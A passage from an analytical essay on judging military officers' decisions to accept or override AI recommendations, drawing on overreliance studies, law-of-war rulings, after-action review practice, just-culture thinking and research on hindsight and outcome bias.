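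According to *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), researchers often judge reliance by whether the AI's suggestion was correct because they have not agreed on what rate of acceptance is right. The paper also lists a test that avoids judging individual cases, under which people rely too much if they accept advice more often than the system is accurate. By the override rule, this test is wrong too. Suppose a system is right 75 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the person has no other information. Accepting every suggestion makes the person right 75 percent of the time. Accepting a random 75 percent of suggestions, which would pass the test, makes the person right only 62.5 percent of the time.

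Scoring agreement and recovery separately comes closer to what a commander needs. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2 percent of the AI's correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2 percent of its wrong ones. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities agreed with 75.8 percent of the correct predictions and recovered from 37.5 percent of the wrong ones. Which display is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

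In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right in 75 percent of cases. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5 percent of trials. In 20.8 percent of all trials they overrode correct advice, which Mishra and colleagues call detrimental overriding, and in 9.7 percent they overrode wrong advice. Overriding was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

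That comparison makes sense for used cars if overestimating a price is no worse than underestimating it. But with the convoy's levels of harm, the same overrides that lowered accuracy would have reduced the total harm. Per hundred trials, overriding wrong advice would prevent 9.7 × 100 = 970 units of harm, and overriding correct advice would cause 20.8 × 20 = 416. Since 75 percent is below the threshold of 83 percent, people with no further information should have overridden every time. People might behave differently if they were sending convoys.

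Grading decisions by outcome does less damage in experiments than in personnel files. Luck largely evens out over thousands of trials, so researchers can fairly compare one group's accuracy with another's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the outcome-graded definition. Applying that definition to one officer on one night is a problem because a single result can depend heavily on luck. Nobody in an operations room could follow it as an instruction either, since the outcome is not yet known.

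Other researchers mix the two standards. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, report that the common definition of overreliance covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating when one shouldn't. To track overreliance over time, they had three language models label 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, this time defining overreliance by conduct, as relying on an AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. But people file such reports when something has gone wrong, so the count leaves out cases where someone failed to check and nothing went wrong.

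### The standard in law

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In late 1944, German forces under Lothar Rendulic devastated Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, as they retreated. According to Norsk Folkemuseum's *Scorched earth*, Hitler had ordered the forced evacuation of the whole civilian population of more than 70,000, and the policy affected nearly all buildings and infrastructure in the area. From July 1947 to February 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in a case best known for the killing of hostages in the Balkans. *The Hostages Trial*, a report of the case, records eight convictions and two acquittals.

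Charged with destroying Finnmark, Rendulic pleaded that military necessity had required it, given the situation "as it then appeared to him", according to the judgment quoted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). He had wrongly believed that a Soviet attack was imminent. Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark* reprints the judges' ruling that the conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time" were enough for him to conclude honestly that the destruction was urgently necessary. He "may have erred in the exercise of his judgment", the judges wrote, but he had committed no crime. They convicted him on other charges.

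*Honest Errors?* (Swedish Defence University, 2021) calls this ruling the foundation of the Rendulic Rule, now a key principle of the customary law of war. The ruling has two limits as a guide to grading officers. The judges decided only that Rendulic's error wasn't criminal, so they did not have to say whether he had decided well. They also relied on the honesty of his belief, and a commander can honestly believe something that a few hours of reconnaissance would have disproved.

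States later adopted stricter wording. Several made declarations when they joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of international armed conflicts, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* collects them. Austria declared in 1982 that the information "actually available" to the commander was decisive. In 1990 Canada referred to information "reasonably available" and ruled out judging commanders on anything that came to light later. In 1986 Belgium referred to the relevant information then available that it had been "feasible for him to obtain". These differences would matter to the watch officer if the report of suspicious activity were unread in another office. The officer might be safe under Austria's wording, but under Belgium's a reviewer would ask how hard the report would have been to get.

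The declarations concern whether an attack was lawful, and a lawful decision can still be a poor one. But they show that states accept the principle for some of the most serious accusations a commander can face.

The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its Supreme Court adopted a comparable standard for the police in Graham v. Connor (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, had hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and police injured him before they learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, rather than with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", and must disregard the officer's private motives, good or bad. Under this test an honest mistake is a defence only if it was also reasonable,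 so the test is a better model for grading than the Finnmark acquittal.

### What the officer should have known

If reviewers considered only what an officer knew, the officer would benefit from knowing as little as possible. Reviewers therefore have to ask what the officer should have known. Critics can fairly suspect that this question will bring hindsight back, because after an ambush every missed report looks like one that somebody should have read.

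The arithmetic of the override rule can set the limit without using the result. Suppose, as before, that a report comes in on one night in ten. An officer who never looks for reports and always accepts the advice loses a convoy on 7.5 percent of nights, an expected loss of 7.5. An officer who always looks accepts the advice on nights without a report and overrides it on nights with one, for an expected loss of 5.9 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 14). Looking therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.6 a night, or about a twelfth of the loss from a delay. If looking takes two minutes, the officer should have looked. If it would have meant holding the convoy for an hour while another headquarters searched its files, the officer's ignorance may have been reasonable.

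On this account, an officer who doesn't check for a report when checking is easy is at fault every night, including the nine nights in ten when there is no report to find. The fault is no greater if an ambush follows. Many people will find that hard to accept, but anyone who would give the careless officer a worse grade after an ambush is grading the result.

What an officer should have known also depends on what the force provided. Guo and colleagues note that people may misjudge how often an AI is right because nobody has told them its accuracy. If the command never told the watch officer how often the tool had been wrong, the command is partly at fault. Reviewers faced similar questions after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

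### Disputed estimates and poor forecasters

No watch officer knows that the tool has exactly a 70 percent chance of being right, and two reviewers may estimate it differently. Often this doesn't matter. If one says 60 percent and the other 80, both estimates are below the 83 percent threshold, so both reviewers should conclude that overriding was sound. If they say 75 and 90 percent, they will disagree about the right choice, but the wrong choice adds little to the expected loss. Accepting adds only 10 on the first estimate, and overriding adds only 8 on the second. Where reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, reviewers have little reason to punish either choice.

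Reviewers can also disagree about how bad an ambush is compared with a delay. At 70 percent, overriding is sound as long as an ambush is more than about 2.3 times as bad (0.7 / 0.3). A reviewer who has just read the casualty list may put the ratio at fifty, while one who has heard a brigade complain about late fuel may put it at two. A commander can limit this disagreement by telling the operations room beforehand roughly how much delay to accept to avoid a given danger. It also helps if the officer writes down a probability when making the decision, so that reviewers can refer to it later. Psychologists have tested whether people who know an outcome can keep that knowledge out of their estimates.

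A harder case is the officer who reasons correctly from a bad estimate. Von Felten and colleagues describe a common mistake that produces such estimates. In their example, a breast-cancer test detects 80 percent of cancers and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy women, and 1 woman in 100 has the disease. Only about 7 percent of women who test positive once have cancer, but even physicians often say 80 percent because they neglect how rare the disease is. A watch officer could make the same mistake with an equally accurate ambush sensor on a road where the enemy lies in wait one night in a hundred. If the sensor sounds and the officer puts the danger at 80 percent, the expected loss is 80 for using the road and 4 for avoiding it. With the correct estimate of 7 percent, the expected losses are 7 and 18.6.

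The officer who takes the long road makes a choice that fits their own estimate of the risk but not the evidence. The soundness of a decision is judged by what the decider knew or should have known, and someone with this officer's training should have allowed for how rare ambushes were, so the mistake counts against them. A reviewer can still record that the choice followed from the estimate and that the error lay in interpreting the sensor. That error suggests the officer needs training in probability, but it isn't evidence about whether they are too timid.

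A force needs results to identify poor forecasters among officers who don't make such obvious mistakes. If an officer has put the tool's chance of being right at 70 percent on many nights, it should have been right on about 70 percent of them, and only a record of outcomes can show whether it was. A single ambush on a night when the officer put the risk at 5 percent is almost no evidence of bad forecasting, since even officers who forecast perfectly will see an ambush on about one such night in twenty. Fok and Weld warn that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's can make the team perform worse even when they follow a sensible strategy. A force that grades officers on what they knew would therefore still need to collect results to check whether their estimates are reliable.

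## The case for reviewing results without grading anyone

A force that checks its officers' estimates against results depends on honest accounts of what they knew and did. Often only the officer knows that a warning came over the radio, or that approving the route took three seconds. An officer who expects to be graded has a reason to leave such things out. Some trainers and safety researchers therefore want armed forces to study results closely and use them to improve tools, training and procedures, but keep them out of officers' grades.

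### How an after-action review works

The usual military form of this study is the after-action review, in which a unit discusses, after an exercise or operation, what it planned, what happened and why. The US Army's classic guide is Training Circular 25-20, from 1993. Army Study Guide, a site for soldiers, draws on it for a lesson that defines the review as a professional discussion in which soldiers "discover for themselves" what happened, why, and how to do better. The U.S. Army's *FM 7-0 Training* (2021), a field manual, sets out an agenda with four parts:

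1. Review what was supposed to happen.
2. Establish what did happen.
3. Determine what was right or wrong with what happened.
4. Determine how to perform the task to standard next time.

A facilitator leads the discussion without judging anyone's performance. The U.S. Army wants facilitators to ask open-ended questions, speak only when necessary and avoid telling soldiers what was good or bad. If the unit has to identify who did something, it should preferably use a role, such as "the platoon leader", rather than a name. At the end the facilitator leaves so that the unit can talk in private. After a convoy exercise, asking the watch officer "What did you know about the road when the recommendation came up?" gives more room to answer than "Did you check the reports?", which would invite a defensive yes.

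The Army adopted its rule that a review is not a critique after trying critiques first. At the National Training Center, units spent 14 days in simulated desert combat against a skilled resident enemy, and in the early years the staff critiqued each unit's performance after the battles. According to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*, the staff expected units to benefit visibly but did not get the results they wanted. The Army explained its preference for self-discovery in an older training manual, claiming that troops gain far more from working out their own successes and mistakes than from listening to someone else's list of them.

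Officers can also learn from an exercise whether an override was necessary, which they seldom can in real operations. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force explains that side's plan. If the watch officer overrode the tool and the convoy took the longer road, the opposing commander can say whether anyone was waiting on the shorter one.

The purpose of a formal evaluation, by contrast, is to rate a unit as trained, practiced or untrained on each task, based on published standards. Officers also receive individual evaluations, which affect their careers. In From the Green Notebook's *The Internal AAR* (2026), an officer describes replaying every mistake after a disappointing evaluation and says it would have been easiest to become defensive or reject the feedback. The essay offers the after-action review, whose purpose is not punishment, as a better model for dealing with criticism.

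In practice, reviewing and grading overlap. The person who observes a unit in training often also leads its review, and the unit sends its after-action report to the next higher commander. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), which announced the newest circular on reviews, describes reviews as a primary tool for assessing training proficiency. The U.S. Marine Corps tells leaders that discussions must not embarrass Marines, but its report also contains the evaluation results and goes to the next commander. These ratings mostly concern units and tasks, but when a report criticises "the watch officer" on a given night, everyone in the headquarters knows who that was.

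### Starting from the result

The agenda makes a review vulnerable to hindsight bias. Participants settle what happened before they discuss what was right or wrong, so they already know about the ambush when they consider the watch officer's choice. The order is sensible, because people who disagree about the events can't usefully discuss their causes. But it puts participants in the same position as Fischhoff's readers who knew how the Gurkha campaign ended.

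Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, list hindsight bias among the threats to valid lessons. They cite an earlier study by Zakay in which managers evaluating their own decisions were strongly influenced by the results and treated the outcome as the most important sign of a good decision. Ellis and Davidi hope that a review will help by making people confront other views of the same events. Comparing several accounts can correct one person's memory of when a report arrived, but it does much less to reduce hindsight bias when all the participants know the result.

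A mistaken lesson can also do more harm than a mistaken grade. Suppose the enemy ambushes a convoy on a quiet night and the unit concludes that nobody should trust the tool on that road. On the earlier figures, that rule would add 14 to the expected loss of every quiet night, and all the unit's watch officers would follow it.

A facilitator can reduce the danger by having the watch officer describe, before the unit discusses the result, what was on the screen, what had come in by radio, and how likely the tool had seemed to be right. Written estimates and logs would help, since hindsight can distort the officer's memory too. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of the research for child-welfare agencies, reports that reviews work particularly well when they include objective records such as a video or documents. Participants who lived through an ambush already know the result,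 but a force can sometimes keep it from outside reviewers.

A language model could assemble a timeline for the review from the logs in minutes, saving the staff an evening's work. But if its draft opened with the ambush and then listed every earlier sign of danger, the unit would start its discussion from an account shaped by hindsight. A draft that stopped at the moment of decision would be safer, though it would still lack anything the officer had heard that nobody had logged.

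### What the studies measured

Ellis and Davidi ran their experiment with 98 soldiers in an elite unit of the Israel Defense Forces who were learning to navigate on foot. Each soldier memorised a route and then walked it alone without using a map, trying to find about five points as quickly as possible. After each exercise a commander spent about 15 minutes reviewing it with him. In one company the commanders asked only about failures, as was customary. In the other they also asked about the decisions that had led to success.

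Scores depended mainly on speed and on how many points the soldier found. Over three increasingly hard exercises, the average score rose by about 17 points (from 54.4 to 71.3) in the company that reviewed only failures, and by 30 points (from 46.4 to 76.4) in the company that reviewed both failures and successes.

The result is only suggestive. Ellis and Davidi had just two companies, so other differences between them could have affected the scores. The company that improved more had also started lower and had more room to recover from a bad first day. Ellis and Davidi report the difference in improvement as statistically significant, but their test statistic, F(1, 74) = 3.795, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

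They also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about one success and one failure and counted the causes each soldier gave. At the start, soldiers named about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. After a week of reviewing both successes and failures, soldiers in the second company named 7.3 causes for a success, while those in the first company, which had reviewed only failures, still named 4.0. When the first company later began reviewing successes as well, its soldiers named 7.1. The groups were small, but this is better evidence that such reviews change how people think about success than that they improve navigation.

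Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013) combined 46 samples, with a total of 2,136 participants or teams, to compare debriefs with no debrief. On average, the debriefed groups scored 0.67 standard deviations higher (d = 0.67), where the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. The paper describes this as a 25 percent improvement, which appears to mean a gain in rank, not a 25 percent rise in scores. The average person who had a debrief would do better than about 75 percent of those who had none, instead of 50 percent.

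The average effect falls to 0.54 without three unusually large results. The average was 0.58 in studies with objective measures of performance and 1.07 in those that relied on subjective ratings. Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75 and those without one 0.25, but the second figure comes from only two samples. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks, and 28 were medical. The findings therefore apply more directly to training than to a headquarters at war.

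A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a larger average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz and colleagues (2022). It covered attitudes, knowledge and teamwork as well as task performance, so the two averages may not measure the same thing. According to QIC-WD, the meta-analysis also found that team reviews worked better when the team led them, while individual reviews worked better when an expert did. The degree of structure made little difference. The finding on individual reviews favours having someone who knows the tool and the job lead the review of a watch officer's reliance decision.

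These averages don't test the claim that grades destroy candour, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only reviews with a developmental, nonpunitive purpose. They excluded performance appraisals because research had found that people rate less accurately when they know that administrative decisions depend on the ratings. People who expect punishment are also more defensive and less willing to share information. This evidence supports the claim indirectly, but the meta-analysis shows only that ungraded reviews do better than no review.

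The Israeli soldiers, moreover, learned from the reviews even though they were graded. Their commanders scored every exercise, and the soldiers knew they could lose their place in the unit if they failed the final navigation exam. But a watch officer can hide that he ignored a report far more easily than a navigator can hide that he missed a point on the route. Grades probably do more damage when the review depends on facts that only the person under review can supply.

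### Safety privilege and just culture

Military aviation protects what witnesses disclose by running two separate investigations. After a serious accident, the US Air Force normally convenes a safety board, which tries to find the causes and prevent another accident, and then an accident board, which prepares a public report and preserves evidence for legal proceedings. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use statements made under that promise to discipline the witnesses. This protection is known as safety privilege. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), an injured pilot had sued companies over the equipment he used to eject, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force refuse to give the companies confidential statements made to safety investigators.

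The privilege covers a witness's confidential statements and the safety board's deliberations, but does not give immunity for the act. Flight recordings and maintenance logs can go to both boards. The accident board can question the pilot again, and a commander can punish recklessness based on the evidence it gathers. Safety investigators therefore do not have to decide who was reckless. If they find signs of a crime, they are expected to alert the commander who convened the board so that others can investigate.

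If the same division applied to decision-support systems, the recommendation, the data and the record of clicks would be available to everyone, while the officer's explanation to the safety board would stay confidential. But the existing privilege would seldom help the watch officer, because it applies to accidents, and a convoy lost to an enemy ambush would normally count as a combat loss. A force that wanted candid accounts of such losses would have to extend the privilege to cover them.

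Safety researchers use the term "just culture" for a broader attempt to protect people who make honest mistakes without excusing everything. The psychologist James Reason described it in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He rejected a blanket amnesty because colleagues would think it unfair to leave outrageous behaviour unpunished. In a just culture, people can report errors safely and know which conduct the organisation will not accept. For Reason, unacceptable conduct includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification.

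To find the line, he asks whether the person meant to cause harm, was under the influence of drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a clear and workable rule. He also asks whether a peer with similar training might have done the same in those circumstances, which safety researchers call the substitution test.

Suppose every watch officer on the roster approves the tool's routes within seconds because headquarters demands an answer in one minute. The substitution test would clear the officer on duty and direct attention to headquarters. The practice would still be unsound, because looking for reports would lower the expected loss. The test compares people with their peers, so it can help decide whether to punish someone but cannot establish whether the decision was good.

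Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, is more sceptical about the line itself. In *Just Culture* (2007) he argues that recklessness is a judgement made by somebody with authority, usually after the act has ended badly, and not a property that investigators discover in the act, so a fair system has to settle who makes that judgement. In later editions he puts more weight on repairing the harm, asking who has been hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need.

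Dekker's objection is serious for Reason's test, which depends on what the person knew. After an ambush, reviewers can easily convince themselves that the officer must have realised the danger. A force can limit this by defining reckless conduct before anything goes wrong. For example, it could treat it as misconduct to open a warning about a route and then approve that route without recording a reason, even if the convoy arrives safely.

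### The acceptance that nobody complained about

A lucky acceptance is the hardest case for a review to notice. The unit planned for the convoy to arrive and it did, so the first two parts of the agenda match and there seems to be nothing to discuss. Ellis and Davidi explain that people look for an explanation when a failure exposes a gap between plan and result, but become more confident in their old way of doing things after a success. They add that people who do review a success may be surprised to find that it was an accident.

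The convoy figures show how much a unit can miss. Suppose a watch officer reads every report but always accepts the tool's advice, and reports of suspicious activity arrive on 100 of 1,000 nights. The officer loses 45 convoys on nights without a report, when accepting was sound, and 30 on nights with one, when it was not. A unit that reviewed only its losses would review 75 decisions, 45 of them sound, and would miss the 70 bad decisions after which the convoy got through. If it instead reviewed every night with a report, it would do 100 reviews and find all 100 bad decisions.

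The unit should therefore choose what to review by the warnings it received rather than by the losses. Army doctrine allows this, because it tells leaders to emphasise the standard for a task and not to judge success or failure. If the standard for a watch officer is to weigh the latest reports before approving a route, the convoy's safe arrival does not show that the officer met it.

The facilitator could then ask what the officer knew about the road, how likely the tool seemed to be right, and what information would have led to an override. It can be especially useful to ask whether the officer would send ten more convoys on ten similar nights. On the earlier figures, about three would drive into an ambush, which the officer may find harder to accept than one night that ended well. The answers may also reveal a fault outside the operations room. For example, the tool may be unable to receive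 fresh reports, or the screen may show its recommendation before the officer can see those reports.

Such an admission can be worth a great deal to the force. If it persuades another watch officer who never looked for reports to start looking every night, then on the earlier figures it saves 160 over a hundred nights, which is more than the loss of a convoy. The officer who made the admission gains nothing from this, and nobody had known about the mistake until then.

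### When the record reaches a promotion board

Overrides pose the opposite problem. In the review, the report of suspicious activity explains why the officer sent the convoy the long way round. A summary sent up the chain of command may record only that the officer delayed a convoy to avoid a road that turned out to be safe. An officer who accepted the tool's advice on a similar night without mentioning the report would usually have nothing to explain and could blame the tool for any loss.

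Ordinary after-action reviews offer little protection against this. Commanders keep the reports and pass them to the next higher commander, who may also help evaluate the officer. Participants get no promise about their statements like the one safety investigators give aviators. A law passed in 2019 required that boards considering regular officers for promotion to major or above see credible adverse information, including substantiated findings from official investigations. A unit's own review is not an official investigation, but what an officer admits there could prompt one.

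Officers use the phrase "zero-defect culture" for a service in which one recorded mistake can end a career. They have in mind officers like McCaffree of the Wasp and Vavasseur, who both missed promotion after fatal accidents. On 30 September 2025, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told generals and admirals at Quantico that honest mistakes should not define a career. He announced changes to how long adverse information stays in personnel records, so that minor infractions would not follow people forever. He also announced an overhaul of the inspector-general system, which handles misconduct complaints, and promised to end anonymous complaints.

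These changes have opposing effects on candour. An officer who expects the record of a minor error to be deleted has less to fear from admitting it. But a sergeant who saw a watch officer approve a route despite a warning may report it only if anonymity prevents the officer from finding out who did. Shorter retention also doesn't help an officer whose promotion board meets next spring, when the record will still be on file.

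Even a review that leaves no record can affect the people in it. *How organizations learn*, a study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron, found that they served for social comparison and social control as well as for correcting errors. Pilots who discuss each other's flying after a mission also learn who flies well, which may push them to prepare harder but may also tempt them to slant their accounts. Keeping the record from a promotion board would remove only some of the pressure.

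### What an ungraded review leaves undone

A review with no consequences at all may change nothing. Darling, Parry and Moore (2005) claim in *Learning in the Thick of It* that after-action reviews identify past mistakes but rarely improve later performance. A summary of the article published by CBS News describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project that had stumbled twice before and realised that the team was "discovering" the same mistakes again. AOKM's *After Action Reviews*, a fact sheet for the Army, warns that units may come to hold reviews only because others expect them, or skip them when time runs out.

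Defenders of ungraded reviews can answer that a review should have consequences for procedures rather than people. The Army wants a unit to decide who will make each recommended change, and its newest circular covers follow-up such as immediate retraining and revised operating procedures. In the convoy case, a review might assign someone to connect the tool to the report system by the end of the month. A commander could hold that person to the deadline without punishing the officer whose admission revealed the gap. Darling and colleagues' model of good practice is also an Army unit, the brigade that plays the enemy in training and keeps adjusting between battles.

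That answer does not help with an officer who hears the same lesson five times and ignores it. At some point the commander has to decide whether this person should run an operations room, and that decision is a grade. Promotion boards also have to choose among officers. If a force withheld all review material from the boards, they would rely more on visible successes and failures, the evidence most exposed to outcome bias. A force can keep grades out of a review, but it still needs some other fair way to judge its officers.

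People harmed by a decision also have a claim. Soldiers who survive an ambush may take part in the review and hear the watch officer's account, but the families of those who died will not, and civilians hit by a strike are almost never present. These families and civilians may want to know who made the decision and whether that person will make others like it. Some of what they ask for is also a legal duty, since the Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of grave breaches, and a lessons-learned session cannot fulfill that duty.

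Dekker takes the claim seriously, because an honest account and a promise of repair can matter to victims as much as punishment does. But confidentiality makes it hard to give them that account. The Air Force addresses this with an accident board, which publishes a report on what happened. Families cannot read what a pilot told the safety investigators in confidence, but they can read the board's report, and the Air Force can still punish the pilot on the evidence behind it.

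## Can reviewers who know the result set it aside?

An accident board knows that the aircraft crashed before it examines the pilot's actions. Reviewers of an officer's decision to accept or override AI advice usually know the result beforehand too. Grading officers only on what they knew or should have known assumes that reviewers can ignore the result. If reviewers can't, a force that adopts this standard may keep grading by results while believing it has stopped. Psychologists have tested the assumption since the 1970s on students, doctors and, in two studies, Israeli officers.

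### How far a known result moves an estimate

The passage about the Gurkhas was one of four that Fischhoff used in 1975. Another described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two described patients in psychotherapy. Each had four possible endings, and he told some readers that a particular ending was the true one, whether it was or not. Six runs of the experiment produced 24 comparisons between readers who had been told an ending and readers who hadn't. In all 24, the readers who had been told the ending thought it more probable. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and the largest was the 23-point shift for a British victory.

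He also expressed the shift as a change in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hearing an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it (1.96 times on average, ranging from 1.2 to 3.5). The increase tended to be largest for unlikely endings.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when hindsight bias would change the verdict on the watch officer. Accepting the tool's advice becomes unsound once the danger on the road passes about 17 percent, and on the quiet night the danger was 5 percent. A reviewer who knows about the ambush and doubles the odds would put the danger at about 9.5 percent. One who multiplies the odds by 3.5 would put it at about 16 percent and still conclude that accepting was sound. To reach the 30 percent imagined earlier, a reviewer would have to multiply the odds by eight. Doubling the odds changes the verdict only if the real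 danger was between about 9 and 17 percent. Hindsight bias of this size therefore changes verdicts mainly in close cases, which may be common among the decisions that people contest.

Fischhoff then asked whether people can undo the shift. Eighty students read the passages with an ending attached and had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, which was not reliably less than the original shift of 10.8. Another 94 students had to guess how fellow students who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points. Their task was close to that of a reviewer, who must work out how the road looked to somebody who didn't know about the ambush. The 94 students also assumed that the others had seen the same facts as important, when those facts stood out only to someone who knew the ending.

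People have trouble remembering their own earlier views too. Shortly before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. A watch officer who tells an inquiry in good faith how dangerous the road had seemed may be wrong in the same way.

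Later researchers have repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and found effects of different sizes. Chen and colleagues (2021) ran it with 890 participants, and FORRT records an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint also titled *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no reliable difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12.

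Averages over many studies fall in between. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing a result and giving it a higher probability, or about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knows the result gives a higher estimate than about 65 percent of people who don't. Effects were larger for general-knowledge almanac questions than for real events and case histories, which are closer to what a reviewer reads.

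Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the bias small. They calculated that it would change nobody's decision in some conditions, and the decisions of between 7 and 27 percent of people in the worst conditions.

### Rating a decision when the odds are known

The heart operation was one of 15 medical cases in the first of Baron and Hershey's five studies of outcome bias. Seven pairs differed only in the result, and the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average on a scale from −3 to 3. Students rated the success higher in 44 percent of the pairs and the failure higher in 9 percent. They rated the rest equally, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer from memory. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count, one was unsure and seven said no, although those seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results,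 but all four had rated successes higher on average.

One possible explanation is that a result draws attention to the arguments it bears out. After a death on the operating table, the 8 percent risk seems a stronger objection than it did before. Baron and Hershey asked 41 students to rate the arguments as well as the decisions. The result changed how much weight students gave the arguments when a physician had chosen the operation, but not when the patient had chosen it or in cases about whether to order a test. It changed their ratings of the decisions in all these cases, so attention can't be the whole explanation.

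In medical cases, graders may suspect that the doctor knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles settled by a roulette wheel, where nobody could know more than the odds. In one, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. Forty students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. Taking the gamble scored an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected his rating when he turned it down. Taking the $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. An officer who sends a convoy by the long road may likewise be graded lower if a patrol later reports that the short road was clear.

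In the fourth study, 29 students also predicted how competent each physician would be in future. Even after Baron and Hershey left out students who thought the result should affect their predictions, predicted competence was 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after a good result. The difference is small, and students gave identical scores in 62 percent of the pairs. But a promotion board is also trying to predict competence, and it sees far fewer cases. Some students who defended using results treated luck as a lasting trait, and one wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

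The last study, with 111 students from Baron's course on decision making, put the result in conflict with the quality of the choice. Each student imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, where a red card would win them $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards. Nobody knew the mix in the other, the mystery deck. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible if the first card was black, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but a mistake if it was red.

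When both draws won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing, although the losing classmate had chosen better.

The original participants were small groups of students at one American university. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. Each person read only one version, as a real reviewer would. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. These effects are two to three times the average for hindsight bias, although ratings and probabilities aren't quite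 comparable measures.

Aiyer and colleagues asked these participants whether one should take the result into account, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average answer was above 4. Only 44 people leaned towards no, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). The difference was 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.1.

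Baron and Hershey's students had mostly answered the other way, so a force can't assume that its reviewers already accept the standard it wants them to apply. Some of the online participants may have read "the outcome" as including the prospects the patient faced, which should count. If so, the instruction to reviewers needs to be more precise than the question was.

### Doctors and officers as graders

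The people who grade officers know the job, but that may not protect them from outcome bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when it was made temporary. In the convoy case, the equivalent would be two ambushes after the same decision, one that damages a truck and one that kills six soldiers.

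The cases came from a long-running study of malpractice claims. *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, a report from the anaesthesia safety foundation APSF, explains that the study relied on independent reviewers to decide how much substandard care had contributed to injuries. Any reviewer bias would therefore have affected the study's advice on preventing injuries.

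Supervisors who grade trainees resemble an officer's superiors even more closely. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center marked diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Only the final sentence of each case varied, giving the patient a good or bad outcome. The average mark out of ten was 6.26 with a good outcome and 5.25 with a bad one, where 5 or below meant insufficient. Yet most of the supervisors' written feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning. Evidently, reviewers can write mostly about reasoning while the outcome affects the mark. Similarly, only about one in six of the online participants gave the outcome as the reason for their rating.

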